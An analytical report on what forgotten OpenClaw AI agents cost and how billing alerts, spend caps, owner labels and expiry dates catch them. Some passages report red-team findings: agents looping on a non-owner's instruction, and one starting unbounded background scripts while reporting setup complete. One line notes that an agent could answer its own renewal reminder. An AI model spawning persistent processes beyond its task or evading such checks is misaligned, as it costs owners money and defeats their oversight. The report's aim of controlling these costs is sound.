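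Four daily scheduled jobs and some replies in group chats each used more tokens than the heartbeats. OpenClaw had never compacted any of the ongoing conversations, because the model's input limit was so high that none had come near it, so every call resent a transcript that had grown for days or weeks.

Some of the work was also pointless. A scheduled job sent the user a question each morning, and the heartbeat checklist told the agent to send it if the job had not. After the job ran, each heartbeat loaded the whole transcript to confirm there was nothing to do. With four heartbeats a day, these checks cost more than sending the question.

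The user reset the old conversations, removed the duplicate instruction, reduced the heartbeat to once a day and told OpenClaw to compact transcripts at a smaller size. Daily use fell from about 2.2 million tokens to 256,000.

| | Day before the changes | First full day after |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 14 | 7 |
| Average tokens per call | About 160,000 | About 35,000 |
| Total tokens | About 2.2 million | 256,000 |

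The calls became fewer and shorter, but the shortening reduced token use more. Half as many calls of the old length would still have used about 1.1 million tokens, while fourteen calls of the new length would have used about half a million.

This compares one day with another on a single account, and the change may not last. The new compaction rule had not yet applied to any conversation, so most of the reduction came from the resets, and the transcripts had begun to grow again. The dollar saving is also uncertain because most of the tokens were cache reads. At an input price of $2 per million tokens, the reduction would be worth about $117 a month if every token were billed at full price, but only about $12 if every token were read from the cache at a tenth of that price.

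The formula counts only heartbeats, but the logs show that an agent nobody uses may also run a morning summary, a weekly report and several reminders. To include them, an account holder needs to list every scheduled job, multiply each job's monthly calls by its cost per call, and add up the results. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a daily job that sends 160,000 tokens costs about $10 a month, half as much as the 6,000-token agent's 1,440 monthly heartbeats.

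Measured token counts should replace estimates wherever logs are available. The account holder can then see whether less frequent heartbeats or a shorter history would save more. Halving the number of heartbeats halves their cost if the history stays the same length, but it doesn't change the cost of other jobs.

### What OpenClaw users write about cost

Single cases can't show how often people have trouble with these costs. Ma and colleagues looked for patterns in 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or one of its earlier names.

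They used a language model to select posts in which people described their own experience. They then used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to record which human value was at stake in each post, such as affordability or privacy, and which of 18 aspects of the agent the post concerned. They also used it to record whether the value was met and any outcome for the user that the post mentioned. The main analysis covers 73,093 posts and comments.

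"Resource accounting" (tokens, quotas, usage limits and bills) had the worst result of the 18 aspects. The value at stake was met in 3,347 of 9,483 posts (35.3 percent), compared with 54.6 percent across the whole collection.

The posts give some idea of why. According to Ma and colleagues, people objected to spending they had not asked for or could not see, and rarely complained that the price itself was too high. One user had been "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day" to run one of Anthropic's models, which matches the half-hourly default. Another reported more than 100,000 input tokens per message, even when writing only "test", despite setting an alert at 40,000. These cases involve the schedule and the long context that drive the cost in the formula, though the posts do not show what either user paid in a month.

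Ma and colleagues also try to separate the problem of accounting from the problem of cost. They find that posts about affordability and resource use were positive 3.5 percentage points more often than expected from the aspects they discussed, and conclude that the shortfall lies in resource accounting rather than in the values themselves. This comparison can hardly separate the two problems, because 96.1 percent of all resource-accounting posts belonged to the affordability group. The expected rate for those posts therefore comes almost entirely from the posts themselves.

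The coding seems adequate for a broad result like the 35.3 percent. Six people reviewed 400 posts and agreed with the model's labels 90 percent of the time on the aspect of the agent and 99 percent on whether the value was met. But they saw the labels before deciding, which may have made agreement more likely, and Ma and colleagues had used the same 400 posts to develop the categories. In a separate trial of 50 posts, the first selection step missed about a fifth of the posts that described personal experience.

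The 35.3 percent is a share of posts, and a dissatisfied user who posted ten times counts ten times, so it does not mean that 65 percent of OpenClaw users overspent. GPT-5 mini also had instructions to count a value as not met when the writer asked for something missing, so a request for a better cost display could count against the agent even if the bill was small. The posts come from early adopters in the first months of OpenClaw's popularity, before the change from heartbeats to ordinary scheduled jobs.

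Like the published accounts of cloud bills, the posts leave out most forgotten workloads. Someone who set up an agent in February and forgot it by March would appear in the data only if something, perhaps the bill, had reminded them.

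## Comparing the agent's cost with the thresholds

Whether an unused agent gets noticed on a bill depends on how much it costs and whose bill it appears on. Three of the agents already priced cover most of the cost range. The small-context agent sends 6,000 tokens with each heartbeat and costs $49 a month, $29.20 for a rented server and $20 for the model. The large-context agent sends 120,000 tokens with each heartbeat and costs $378 a month on the same server. The GPU agent runs an open-weight model on a GPU rented at 50 cents an hour and costs $365 a month.

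Suppose all three agents run on AWS machines, and the owners of the small-context and large-context agents buy model calls directly from another company. The table compares each agent's cost with AWS's default anomaly alert, the break-even review price and a private cardholder's statement.

The small account belongs to one person, who normally spends $200 a month on AWS servers and pays by card. A new workload there sets off the alert at a run rate of $100 to $300, depending on how long its cost stays abnormal, and a review breaks even when the workload costs about $1 to $6 a month. The large company spends at least $4,000 a month on servers, so a workload must reach $1,600 or more to set off the alert. A review there breaks even at $33, or at $50 if it might switch off something in use. The statement test for the large company assumes that an employee pays for the agent with a company card.

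| Agent and account | Default AWS alert | Break-even review price | Card statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small context ($49), small account | No. Only $29.20 is on the AWS bill | Yes, if the owner can delete it without help | Probably not. Charges of $20 and $29 look like subscriptions |
| Small context ($49), large company | No. It needs $1,600 | Borderline. It depends on the risk of a mistake | Probably not. The employee doesn't keep the saving |
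| Large context ($378), small account | No. Only $29.20 is on the AWS bill | Yes, even if the review takes three hours | Probably, if the owner reads the statement |
| Large context ($378), large company | No. It needs $1,600 | Yes, if the reviewer can see its model charges separately | Perhaps, if a manager checks each expense |
| GPU ($365), small account | Yes, if the cost stays abnormal for nine days | Yes, even if the review takes three hours | Probably, if the owner reads the statement |
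| GPU ($365), large company | No. It needs $1,600 | Yes, if a review gets as far as a $365 item | Perhaps, if a manager checks each expense |

The statement column is the least certain because the evidence on private customers comes from a few conflicting cases, such as the AWS user who missed a $30 charge for months and the Fly.io customer who queried $1.93.

The large-context agent and the GPU agent cost nearly the same, but only the GPU agent can set off the alert. The default monitor covers the services a customer uses on AWS, so it misses the $348 a month that the large-context agent's owner pays to another company. All of the GPU's cost is on the AWS bill, and at $12 a day, the excess passes $100 on the ninth day.

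That email would do little to reveal a forgotten GPU because it would arrive in the second week, when the owner is probably still using the machine. By the time the owner loses interest, the GPU's cost will probably be part of the baseline.

Splitting the bill can also change the outcome of a review. The small-context agent costs $49, which is more than the basic break-even price of $33. But an analyst who sees only the server finds a charge of $29.20, and one who sees only the model account finds $20. Each could correctly decide that their charge is too small to investigate, and the company would keep paying both.

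Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on what people think their time is worth. SaaStr, a business for software founders run by three people, puts the combined cost of two of its agents at perhaps $500 to $800 a month and calls it "still trivial". It values its output at $2,000 to $4,000 an hour. Suppose a two-hour investigation cost that much per hour, with an even chance that nobody needs the workload and 12 months of savings if nobody does. The break-even price would then be between $667 and $1,333 a month, and none of the three agents would be worth reviewing. However, the hourly figure is an average, and spending two hours checking an agent on a quiet afternoon would not cost the business $4,000 in sales.

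### A loop that cost about a dollar

Published incidents provide a rough check on these verdicts, although people were usually still using the agents involved. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), researchers ran six OpenClaw agents on rented machines and invited twenty colleagues to try to make them fail over two weeks. One colleague, who did not own the agents, told two of them to reply to each other's messages on Discord, a chat service, with their thoughts and a follow-up question.

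According to the first version of the paper, from February 2026, this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. At $20 per million tokens, that is $1.20, or $4 for a 30-day month.

Even this figure is probably too high, because both agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The cost estimates in Tech for Dev's *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, a developer's account of a different mistake, imply about $1 per million tokens for Kimi. At that price, the nine days would have cost 6 cents, and a month would cost 20 cents. That is below any ordinary alert threshold, and even for a private cardholder, half an hour spent investigating the charge would be worth more than the charge itself.

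However, the token count is hard to reconcile with nine days of conversation. An agent that makes one 6,000-token call at each half-hourly heartbeat would send 60,000 tokens in five hours and about 2.6 million in nine days. Either the 60,000 excludes text that the agents sent repeatedly, or the exchange was much shorter.

The exchange does seem to have been much shorter. In the later web version, Shapira and colleagues say it lasted about an hour on 8 February, and they no longer give a token count. They also say the agents ended it by stopping the scheduled jobs that were keeping it going, whereas in the first version the owner intervened after more than a week. The one-hour figure is the better one to use because Shapira and colleagues compared the case studies with the agents' logs when they built the website.

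The correction greatly changes the run rate. If the 60,000 tokens were all used in that one hour, the exchange still cost $1.20 at $20 per million, but continuing at the same pace for an average month would have cost $876, or $44 at $1 per million.

This was not an unattended workload in either version. A researcher started it deliberately, and it ran in a chat channel used by the people running the study, who got the idea from an earlier incident. In that incident, the agents' owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut one down, then learned that a user had been prompting them every few messages. The owner was reacting to the messages, not their cost. People watching a channel can notice a loop that costs pennies, but the experiment cannot show how long a loop would last if nobody were watching.

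Other processes started during the same tests would have been harder to spot on a bill. When a researcher asked one agent to keep checking a file, it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. Scripts like these can run without calling a language model, in which case they add nothing to the bill for a fixed-price server. The other agent in the relay scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. If each check called the model, the job would cost money as a heartbeat does.

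A loop's duration is a poor guide to its cost. Mumega's *What 1.191B Tokens Taught Us About Agent Supervision* describes a loop on 9 May 2026 that used about 1.19 billion tokens in six hours, about 20,000 times the count in *Agents of Chaos*. Its operators had a rule that every progress report from a worker agent should get an immediate reply with the next step, and they had not set a stopping condition. At $1 per million tokens, the loop would cost about $1,190, though discounts for cached text could make the real bill much smaller.

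### A chief executive's $1,000 weekend

Spending on that scale is easier to notice. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, was writing code with Claude from his phone over a weekend. At dinner, he looked at a dashboard of his AI use and saw that the work had cost $1,000.

This fits the claim that people notice large charges, but only weakly supports it. Jenkins was using the agent himself, had the dashboard on his phone and was already interested in AI spending, since his company keeps a leaderboard of it and he was near the top. He called the $1,000 "not that much", but annoying for one weekend. At $1,000 every two days, the agent would cost $15,000 a month, about 300 times as much as the small-context agent.

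With different payment settings, he would have had two earlier chances to notice the spending. Many of his staff have spending limits and must ask for approval to exceed them, but he had none. His account was prepaid, and whenever the credit ran out, the provider automatically charged his card another $1,000.

With the same settings, an idle agent would rarely trigger a card charge. At $20 a month, the small-context agent would take more than four years to use up $1,000 of credit. The large-context agent would need a new payment about every three months, so someone checking a single month's statement would probably find no charge for it.

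### What can be relied on in the $47,000 story

Many articles about agents mention a much larger bill, and ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) gives the fullest account of it. A company called GetOnStack had four agents that helped users research market data. Two of them got stuck asking each other for help and clarification. The loop ran undetected for 11 days, and the system's costs rose to $47,000 over four weeks.

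The weekly costs in the story do not add up to that total:

| Week | Model costs |
|---|---|
| 1 | $127 |
| 2 | $891 |
| 3 | $6,240 |
| 4 | $18,400 |
| Sum of the four weeks | $25,658 |
| Reported total | $47,000 |
| Difference | $21,342 |

Okodi's *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working* attributes the difference to infrastructure and computing costs that the original post did not itemise, but cites no evidence. This explanation seems unlikely because, according to ZenML, the company later built much more elaborate infrastructure, with monitoring and cost controls, for about $800 a month before it ran any agents.

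The 11 days don't fit either. If the loop ended with the fourth week, it began partway through the third, so it could not have caused the sevenfold rise in the second and can have cost no more than the $24,640 spent in weeks three and four. If it continued past the fourth week at the same daily rate, it would have taken another eight days to reach $47,000, and the story would cover five weeks.

The versions also disagree about how the team found out about the cost. Okodi says someone opened an invoice, and so does Anhaia in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*. In RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, the team checked a dashboard. In Data Party THU's condensed version of the original post, *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, the team watched the bill climb from week to week, which would mean that the cost never went unnoticed.

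These articles all appear to draw on one post by an engineer, Teja Kusireddy, so they do not corroborate one another. ZenML warns that nobody has independently validated the post's claims. Several of the writers also have something to sell. The original post promoted GetOnStack's platform for running agents, Okodi is building a product for monitoring them, and Anhaia's article advertises a guide to them. Some writers may have added details when retelling the story. Anhaia describes one agent repeatedly asking another to clarify "section 3.2", but Okodi says the original post did not even name the agents.

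It is reasonable to accept that an engineer reported an unexpectedly large bill and blamed two agents that kept answering each other. The mechanism is plausible, since a researcher in *Agents of Chaos* produced a similar exchange with a single instruction. The $47,000, the 11 days and the invoice are too uncertain to use as evidence about when people notice a cost.

Even if the weekly figures are right, they describe a system in use whose costs grew sevenfold in a week. The second week cost $764 more than the first, which would have met both conditions of AWS's default alert if the charges had been on an AWS bill that the detector covered. An idle agent that costs a steady $49 a month produces no such jump.

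### How an agent's bill differs from a server's

Some features of an agent's bill make it easier to notice than a server bill of the same size. The most useful is that the cost can rise after the owner stops using the agent, as it does when each heartbeat adds to the conversation that the next one sends. An anomaly detector could flag such an increase, which the forgotten test server's bill never showed.

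For example, take the agent that starts at 6,000 tokens and adds 250 with every heartbeat. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, it would have spent a total of $100 more than at its original rate by about the fourteenth day. The conversation would reach a limit of 200,000 tokens about three days later, and OpenClaw would have to shorten it. If the detector covered the model bill and still used the original level of spending as its baseline, the owner could get an email about an agent they had already abandoned. The owner would get no email if the history stopped growing earlier or the detector learned to treat the rising pattern as normal.

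Prepaid credit can do more than an alert, because the agent's model calls stop when the money runs out. With $10 of credit and no automatic refill, the small-context agent would stop calling its model after about 15 days, but the server would still cost $29.20 a month. The owner might not notice that the calls had stopped, since an agent with nothing to report is silent anyway.

Companies are also watching AI spending closely now. Lichtenberg cites a survey by WitnessAI, a security company, in which 68 percent of American companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. Uber reportedly used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools within four months. A company that has overspent has a strong reason to go through its bill, but it will probably start with the heaviest users. A forgotten $20 agent would be near the bottom of a leaderboard like Maxio's.

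The agent is also harder to notice if the bills for its server and its model go to different people. A cloud team might see the $29.20 for the server while the model charge goes to the card of an engineer who has left. Deleting the server would end both charges, but only the person paying for the model can see the larger one.

A flat subscription that the owner also uses for other work can hide the agent's model use, because the statement shows the same amount whether the agent runs or not.

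Shared keys can also hide an agent's cost. A key is a secret code that a program sends to a model provider to show which account to charge. Suppose ten engineers share one key and together spend between $1,700 and $2,300 in an ordinary month. An agent that adds $20 would be hard to notice within that variation, and one that adds $348 may look like a busy month. Without separate keys or detailed logs, the company cannot tell from the bill which program made the calls.

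An idle agent also looks busy. Low network traffic or a lack of logins may reveal an unused server, but an agent with a half-hourly heartbeat makes 48 or more model calls a day, and all of them can succeed without doing anything useful. The same is true of calls from an agent stuck in a loop. ZenML points out that such a system can appear healthy by the usual technical measures while it wastes money.

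In a large company, ordinary use can be expensive enough to hide even the large-context agent. According to Cockroach Labs, a database company, Uber's model costs ran from $500 to $2,000 a month per engineer. An extra $348 is less than a quarter of the width of that range. If an engineer's bill rose from $900 to $1,248, a manager would probably assume the engineer had been using the tools more and would have little reason to ask about scheduled jobs.

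The small-context agent is probably harder to notice than a $49 server, because its cost is split between two bills and its activity resembles use. On a small account, the large-context agent could be easier to notice than a server of the same price, especially if its conversation keeps growing or its credit runs out. In a large company with shared keys, it is likely to be harder to notice than the server.

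### Cheaper tokens and heavier use

All of these conclusions depend on the price of tokens. In the Tech for Dev account, a bug used 400 million tokens overnight. The developer compared four providers and estimated that the same mistake would have cost from $22.97 with DeepSeek to about $2,090 with a GPT-5-class OpenAI model. The developer thought only the larger sum would need explaining to the accounting department.

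The next table shows what the two agents' heartbeats would cost, excluding the server, at the price per token implied by each estimate. These prices reflect one developer's mix of input and output tokens, and possibly discounts, so they are only a rough guide to an idle agent's bill.

| Provider or model | Implied price per million tokens | Small context, monthly | Large context, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
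| DeepSeek | $0.06 | $0.50 | $10 |
| Kimi | $0.98 | $9 | $170 |
| Claude Sonnet | $3.11 | $28 | $539 |
| GPT-5 class | $5.23 | $47 | $904 |

The large-context agent would be an obvious target for a review at the highest of these prices. At the lowest, the agent and its server would together cost only $39, about $10 more than the test server.

If token prices fall, the server becomes the larger part of the small-context agent's bill. Token prices would have to fall by about 80 percent, from $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, to bring the agent's total cost below the $33 break-even price. If tokens were free, the owner would still pay $29.20 a month for the server.

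However, a forgotten agent may not benefit from lower prices. If a provider offers them only on a new model, the owner would have to remember the agent and switch it to that model.

Heavier use raises costs. *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI*, from the monitoring software company Splunk, explains that agents plan, retry and hand work to each other, and resend their context at every step. It cites an example from the consultancy EY in which the cost of one customer-service interaction rose from 4 cents to $1.20 in three years, even though token prices fell. If token prices had halved in that time, each interaction would have needed 60 times as many tokens. Gartner estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. Both the EY example and Gartner's estimate concern agents that are doing tasks, so neither figure can be applied directly to the cost of a heartbeat.

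The cost of an agent that nobody uses depends on how much context it had when its owner left and how many scheduled jobs it still runs. If token prices fall by 80 percent but people leave their agents with five times as much context, the input cost of each heartbeat stays the same. If owners also give their agents more daily jobs before forgetting them, the idle cost rises, and more of these agents would pass the thresholds on a small account.

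In a large company, heavier use also raises the spending that people and detectors treat as normal. According to Splunk, a survey of 500 engineering leaders by CloudZero, a cost-management company, found that average AI spending had risen 36 percent to about $85,500 a month. The large-context agent's $348 is 0.4 percent of that. If a rule like AWS's were applied to the whole amount, a new workload would have to cost $34,200 a month before anyone received an email.

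## Getting cheap workloads noticed by means other than price

In a large company, even a $378 agent can stay below the default billing alerts, so an account holder needs controls that don't depend on cost. A record of who owns each workload should come first, because the other controls work better when there is somebody to ask about it.

### A named owner

A workload's owner can say whether anyone still needs it and has permission to switch it off. Whoever creates a server, disk or agent labels it with its purpose and the names of its owner and a deputy. If labeling takes two minutes at $100 an hour, it costs $3.33. With such a label, the accountant who noticed the $29.20 test server could have sent one message instead of paying for a two-hour investigation.

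A workload's owner label goes out of date when the owner leaves or changes jobs. The bill does not show this, but the account holder can find outdated labels by comparing them with the staff list every month. Making the handover of workloads part of the procedure for leaving the company is safer still.

Some model providers tie a key to its owner. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, a personal key stops working when the company removes its user from the organisation. A service-account key, which belongs to a program, keeps working after its creator leaves, as do older keys with no owner. If the engineer who left in May had run an agent on a personal key, removing the engineer's access would have stopped the agent's model calls but not its server. Companies have good reason to use service accounts for programs that must keep running after someone resigns, but noticing those programs then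 depends on the label.

### An expiry date

With an expiry date, the test server would stop unless someone renewed it. A daily script emails the owner two weeks before the date, stops the workload if nobody responds, and deletes it 30 days later if nobody has complained. With 90-day renewals, the server could have run for at most 90 days after the project ended, which would have cost about $86. Without an expiry date, it would have cost an average of $584, assuming a 5 percent chance each month that someone noticed it.

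Renewals also take staff time. Let *L* be the number of days between renewals, *c* the cost of one renewal, *u* the chance that people stop needing the workload within a year, and *g* its daily cost. Renewals cost 365*c*/*L* a year. A workload that people stop needing partway through a period runs for another *L*/2 days on average, so the expected waste is *ugL*/2 a year. The total is lowest when:

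*L* = √(730*c* / (*ug*))

If a renewal costs $3.33 and *u* is 0.5, the best interval is 71 days for the test server, about 20 days for the $378 agent, and 460 days for the two forgotten backups that cost 70 cents a month. Cheaper workloads have longer intervals, but even the backups get an end date. The exact interval matters little, since renewing the test server every 90 days instead of 71 adds only about $1 a year to the total.

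Owners may renew everything out of habit. Signs of this are that nothing ever lapses, or that renewals arrive seconds after the reminder. The script can also break, so each month somebody should count the workloads still running past their expiry dates. If the script stops something people need, they will probably complain within the 30 days before it is deleted.

An agent with access to its owner's email could answer the reminder itself, so renewal should require a login that the agent does not have.

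### A separate key and prepaid balance for each agent

Giving each agent its own API key shows which agent made which calls. OpenRouter sells access to models from many companies, and its *Create a new API key* describes keys that can each have a name, an expiry date and a dollar limit. The limit can reset daily, weekly or monthly, or not at all.

For a forgotten agent, whether the spending limit resets matters more than how high it is. An agent that spends $20 a month on model calls can run indefinitely under a $40 limit that resets monthly, if its key has no expiry date. If the limit never resets, the agent stops after two months, and somebody has to decide whether to pay for more.

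Other providers set limits on groups of keys. According to Google's *Billing*, keys for its Gemini API have no billing settings of their own, and every project on a billing account draws on the same prepaid balance. When the balance reaches zero, all the keys stop at once, so a forgotten agent could help use up the balance and stop the keys people use. A separate balance requires a separate billing account, but it is simpler to give each agent its own project with its own spend cap. Anthropic's equivalent is a workspace with a monthly spend limit, but an organisation can have only 100 workspaces by default.

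Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, recommend prepaid credit and weekly checks of the usage dashboard. Their claim that an empty balance is a circuit breaker that "cannot be bypassed" is too strong. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, automatic reloading is on by default during set-up, and calls may continue for a while after the credit runs out. OpenAI deducts the resulting negative balance from the customer's next purchase.

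The customer should therefore turn automatic reloading off, or at least set a monthly limit on it. With reloading off, if an agent that spends $20 a month runs for ten extra minutes, the extra cost is only about half a cent.

The minimum credit purchase is $5 at OpenAI and $10 at Google. Credits bought from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic expire after a year, so a forgotten agent will stop within 12 months if nobody buys more, however large the balance.

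An agent whose balance has run out cannot write a warning, because it cannot call its model. The program that hosts it can still detect the provider's error code and send the owner a prewritten message.

### A hard cap

A monthly spending limit does not always stop usage. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, calls continue past a project's monthly limit unless the customer also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". Older settings are also worth checking, because a forum post, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes an earlier OpenAI rule under which a project budget only sent alerts.

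A spending cap takes a few minutes to set, but it stops useful work as well as waste. People therefore tend to set it well above normal spending, and a forgotten agent can keep running without reaching it. For example, a $50 monthly cap will never stop a $20 agent that is the only workload in its project.

Google Cloud also lifts its monthly caps automatically at the start of each month. Under a $100 cap, the large-context agent, which makes $348 of model calls a month, would run for about nine days, stop, and start again on the first of the next month. The cap would save $248 a month, but the agent would still cost $100. The documentation describes this reset in detail, so it is a safer guide than Nambi, who writes that the block stays until somebody lifts it.

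Google Cloud's caps cover only four services, including the Gemini API. They do not stop charges for servers and disks, so a cap would not have helped with the test server or a rented GPU.

Users of Google's AI services report both projects blocked below their spending cap and spending that went over it. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user writes that Google blocked their project for about 15 hours when it had spent only ¥9,089. In *~$500 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, another user reports that spending reached €1,006.55 despite a €600 limit. Account holders should therefore watch for both error messages and totals above the cap.

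### A research agent that ran for 92 hours

A cap can also fail because the provider records spending too late. The forum post *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed* describes an example, but it relies on one user's reading of the bill.

The user gave Google's Deep Research Max, an agent that researches a question over many steps, a document of about 65,000 tokens and set a €1 cap. The job failed without showing a charge. The user raised the cap to €8 and tried again, with the same result, then disabled the key. Four days later, the user received an email saying that Google had paused the service because of the cap. The account was €138 overdue, and the billing page showed more than 26 million input tokens. The user concluded that a job reported as failed had kept looping for 92 hours.

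The token count is equivalent to reading the document 400 times, or once every 14 minutes. If the cost built up evenly, it came to €1.50 an hour and passed €8 after a little over five hours. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay on its caps at about 10 minutes. That delay would have added 25 cents, but on this estimate the cap took effect about 87 hours late.

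A cap can act only on spending that the billing system has recorded. If Google counted the tokens only when the job ended, the recorded total would have stayed at zero while the job ran. That would explain the missing charges and the sudden bill, but the post doesn't establish it. Google's billing guide warns that agent sessions may run past a project's cap. In replies to the post, users also describe research jobs that never finished, and Google charged at least one of those users.

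Google cancelled most of the debt after a long exchange with support, but the user still had to pay about €18 and lost €8 of existing credit.

An idle agent with half-hourly heartbeats is less exposed to this problem, because each call is short and the provider can record it soon afterwards. A long research job needs a limit on its running time or number of steps, set in the program that runs it. If the job seems to have failed, the user should check that it has ended, since disabling the key may not stop it.

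### Regular sweeps for unused resources

Some workloads will have no owner or expiry date because whoever created them ignored the rules or did so before the rules existed. A regular sweep can find these workloads, and working through them as a list has a much lower break-even price than investigating each one separately.

Google Cloud's *View and apply idle resources recommendations* describes a free list of idle resources that Google updates daily. Google waits 15 days before marking a resource as idle, so it doesn't flag a disk that someone has detached for an afternoon.

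| Resource | When it counts as idle | Recommended action | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank disk | At least 15 days old and never attached to a server | Delete it | 100% |
| Disk that was once attached | Detached for at least 15 days | Make a snapshot, then delete it | 35–92% |
| Custom disk image | Nobody has made a disk from it for 15 days, and no server template uses it | Delete it | 100% |
| External IP address | Unattached for at least 15 days | Release it | 100% |

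The wait costs little. A disk at $4 a month costs $2 in 15 days.

The test for disks checks whether they are attached to a server, not whether anyone reads the data, so the test server's disk would never appear on the list while the server existed. Following the advice can also leave behind a forgotten snapshot, which still costs money and isn't covered by this list. The account holder should give each snapshot an expiry date and check the billing export for items with neither an owner nor an expiry date.

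### Google's Unattended Project Recommender

On Google Cloud, a project is a container for related resources. Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* describes a tool that looks for whole projects that people have abandoned. By default it examines the last 30 days of:

- calls to Google's services and logins by programs
- network traffic in and out
- billable services
- active servers and databases, stored data and storage requests
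- activity by the project's owners

The tool recommends deleting a project if its use is low and nobody has used an OAuth token, a kind of login credential, in the past 180 days. It recommends assigning a new owner if use is high but every owner has left the company or been inactive in the project for 90 days.

The meaning of "low" depends on the size of the organisation. In one with more than 50 projects, it appears to mean the least active 10 percent. A company with 1,000 projects would then have about 100 candidates even if it needed every project. If it had abandoned 300, the first list would omit about 200 of them, and some would appear only after the company had deleted others.

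With fewer than 50 projects, the test uses absolute limits. To be listed, a project must make fewer than 100 calls a day, use no service except logging, and score zero on everything else. One running server is enough to fail, so the forgotten test server would keep its project off the list even if nobody ever logged in.

The tool ranks its recommendations by security risk and reports the possible saving separately. A 70-cent project with a publicly readable storage bucket can therefore rank above a safe one that costs $1,000 a month. This makes the tool useful for workloads that nobody would investigate to save money.

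*Introducing Unattended Project Recommender* (Melnyk and Inamov, 2021) reports that Google, whose security team had been concerned about abandoned projects for some time, first built a prototype for its own projects. Google found that some projects have little activity by design, for example because they only hold a login token, and that deleting the wrong one could destroy data permanently. It used the prototype to clean up "many" internal projects. The paper gives no count, saving or error rate, so Google's internal use shows only that the method was workable.

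Melnyk and Inamov also report that Decathlon, a sporting goods retailer, deleted 775 projects and "no one complained". Veolia, a waste and water company, tested the tool on more than 3,000 projects, but they don't report how many Veolia deleted. Both examples come from Google's launch announcement, and Google had every reason to choose successes. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that a project was unneeded if people use it only once a year.

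A company can restore a project within 30 days of deleting it, but may not recover all the data. It can reduce the risk by lengthening the observation period to as much as 365 days. The longer wait would add about $320 in charges for a project that costs the same as the test server. A dismissed recommendation stops appearing for that project, so each dismissal should have a review date.

### An unwanted agent that looks busy

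On Google Cloud, the small-context agent would pass these activity tests even if nobody had read its messages for a year, because its server is always on and its heartbeats create network traffic.

Raising the activity threshold would not separate wanted agents from abandoned ones. Suppose two agents check the same inbox every half hour and rarely find anything. One checks for a message its owner urgently wants, and the other belongs to an engineer who has left. Their logs could be identical. The date a person last messaged an agent is a better clue than the number of calls it makes, but the wanted agent may also go months without a message from a person.

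The recommender's test for inactive owners could reveal the second agent. It would recommend a new owner, who could decide whether to keep the agent. But if the original owner is still active elsewhere in the same project, it will recommend no one. A renewal request is a direct way to find out whether anyone wants the agent, so an account holder should rely on ownership and renewal first and use activity data to find workloads that have neither.

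### The cost of lowering alert thresholds

Account holders can also lower the dollar threshold on their anomaly alerts and remove the percentage condition. This produces more false alarms, but account holders can estimate how many beforehand by counting the smaller anomalies in the AWS console.

Suppose the number of harmless anomalies larger than *x* dollars at a company is about 200/*x* a month, and checking each one takes 15 minutes at $100 an hour.

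| Threshold | False alarms per month | Staff time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | 30 minutes | $50 |
| $50 | 4 | 1 hour | $100 |
| $10 | 20 | 5 hours | $500 |
| $1 | 200 | 50 hours | $5,000 |

Lowering the alert threshold from $100 to $10, which is about low enough to catch the test server, adds 18 false alarms and $450 of staff time a month. Removing a $29.20 server saves about $350 over a year, so the extra alerts would have to lead the company to remove at least one or two such servers every month to cover that cost.

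The alert probably wouldn't help, because it arrives when the server starts and people still need the server. The same $450 would pay for 135 renewals at $3.33 each. Staff who receive 20 harmless emails a month might also stop reading them and miss the one about an expensive mistake.

A low threshold makes more sense on a private account, where costs may change unexpectedly only once or twice a year. The owner can often explain a change in a minute. A small fixed budget would work just as well.

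### A review of two agents and ten disks

Suppose a reviewer takes over a company account that contains one agent costing $20 a month, another costing $400, and ten idle disks costing $4 each, for a total of $460 a month. None has an owner or an expiry date. The reviewer's time costs $100 an hour.

The reviewer first looks for owners. The $20 agent runs on a service-account key created by an engineer who has left. Its log shows 48 successful calls a day, but nobody on the engineer's old team wants its messages. The reviewer disables the key and schedules the agent for deletion in 30 days. The $400 agent prepares a report that the sales manager reads every morning. The manager becomes its owner and renews it for 90 days.

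All ten disks are on Google Cloud's idle list. Two are blank. The finance team needs one of the others for the annual accounts, and nobody claims the remaining seven.

| Item | Action | Review time | Monthly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 agent | Disable the key, then delete the agent after 30 days | 30 minutes | $20 |
| $400 agent | Name an owner, renew for 90 days, and give it its own key and a $500 hard cap | 20 minutes | None |
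| Two blank disks | Delete | 5 minutes | $8 |
| Seven unclaimed disks | Make snapshots that expire after 90 days, then delete the disks | 30 minutes | $10–$26, then $28 |
| Finance team's disk | Name an owner and set an expiry date in 12 months | 5 minutes | None |

The review takes 90 minutes and costs $150. It saves $38 to $54 a month at first and $56 once the snapshots expire, so it pays for itself in about three to four months. Over the first year, it saves roughly $620 to $665 before subtracting the cost of the reviewer's time.

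If the reviewer had looked only at the largest charge, they would have examined the agent that people use and missed everything worth deleting. The $500 cap allows for a busy month but will stop that agent if a growing conversation raises its cost by more than a quarter. The reviewer schedules the next check for 90 days later, when the sales manager has to renew the agent and the seven snapshots expire.
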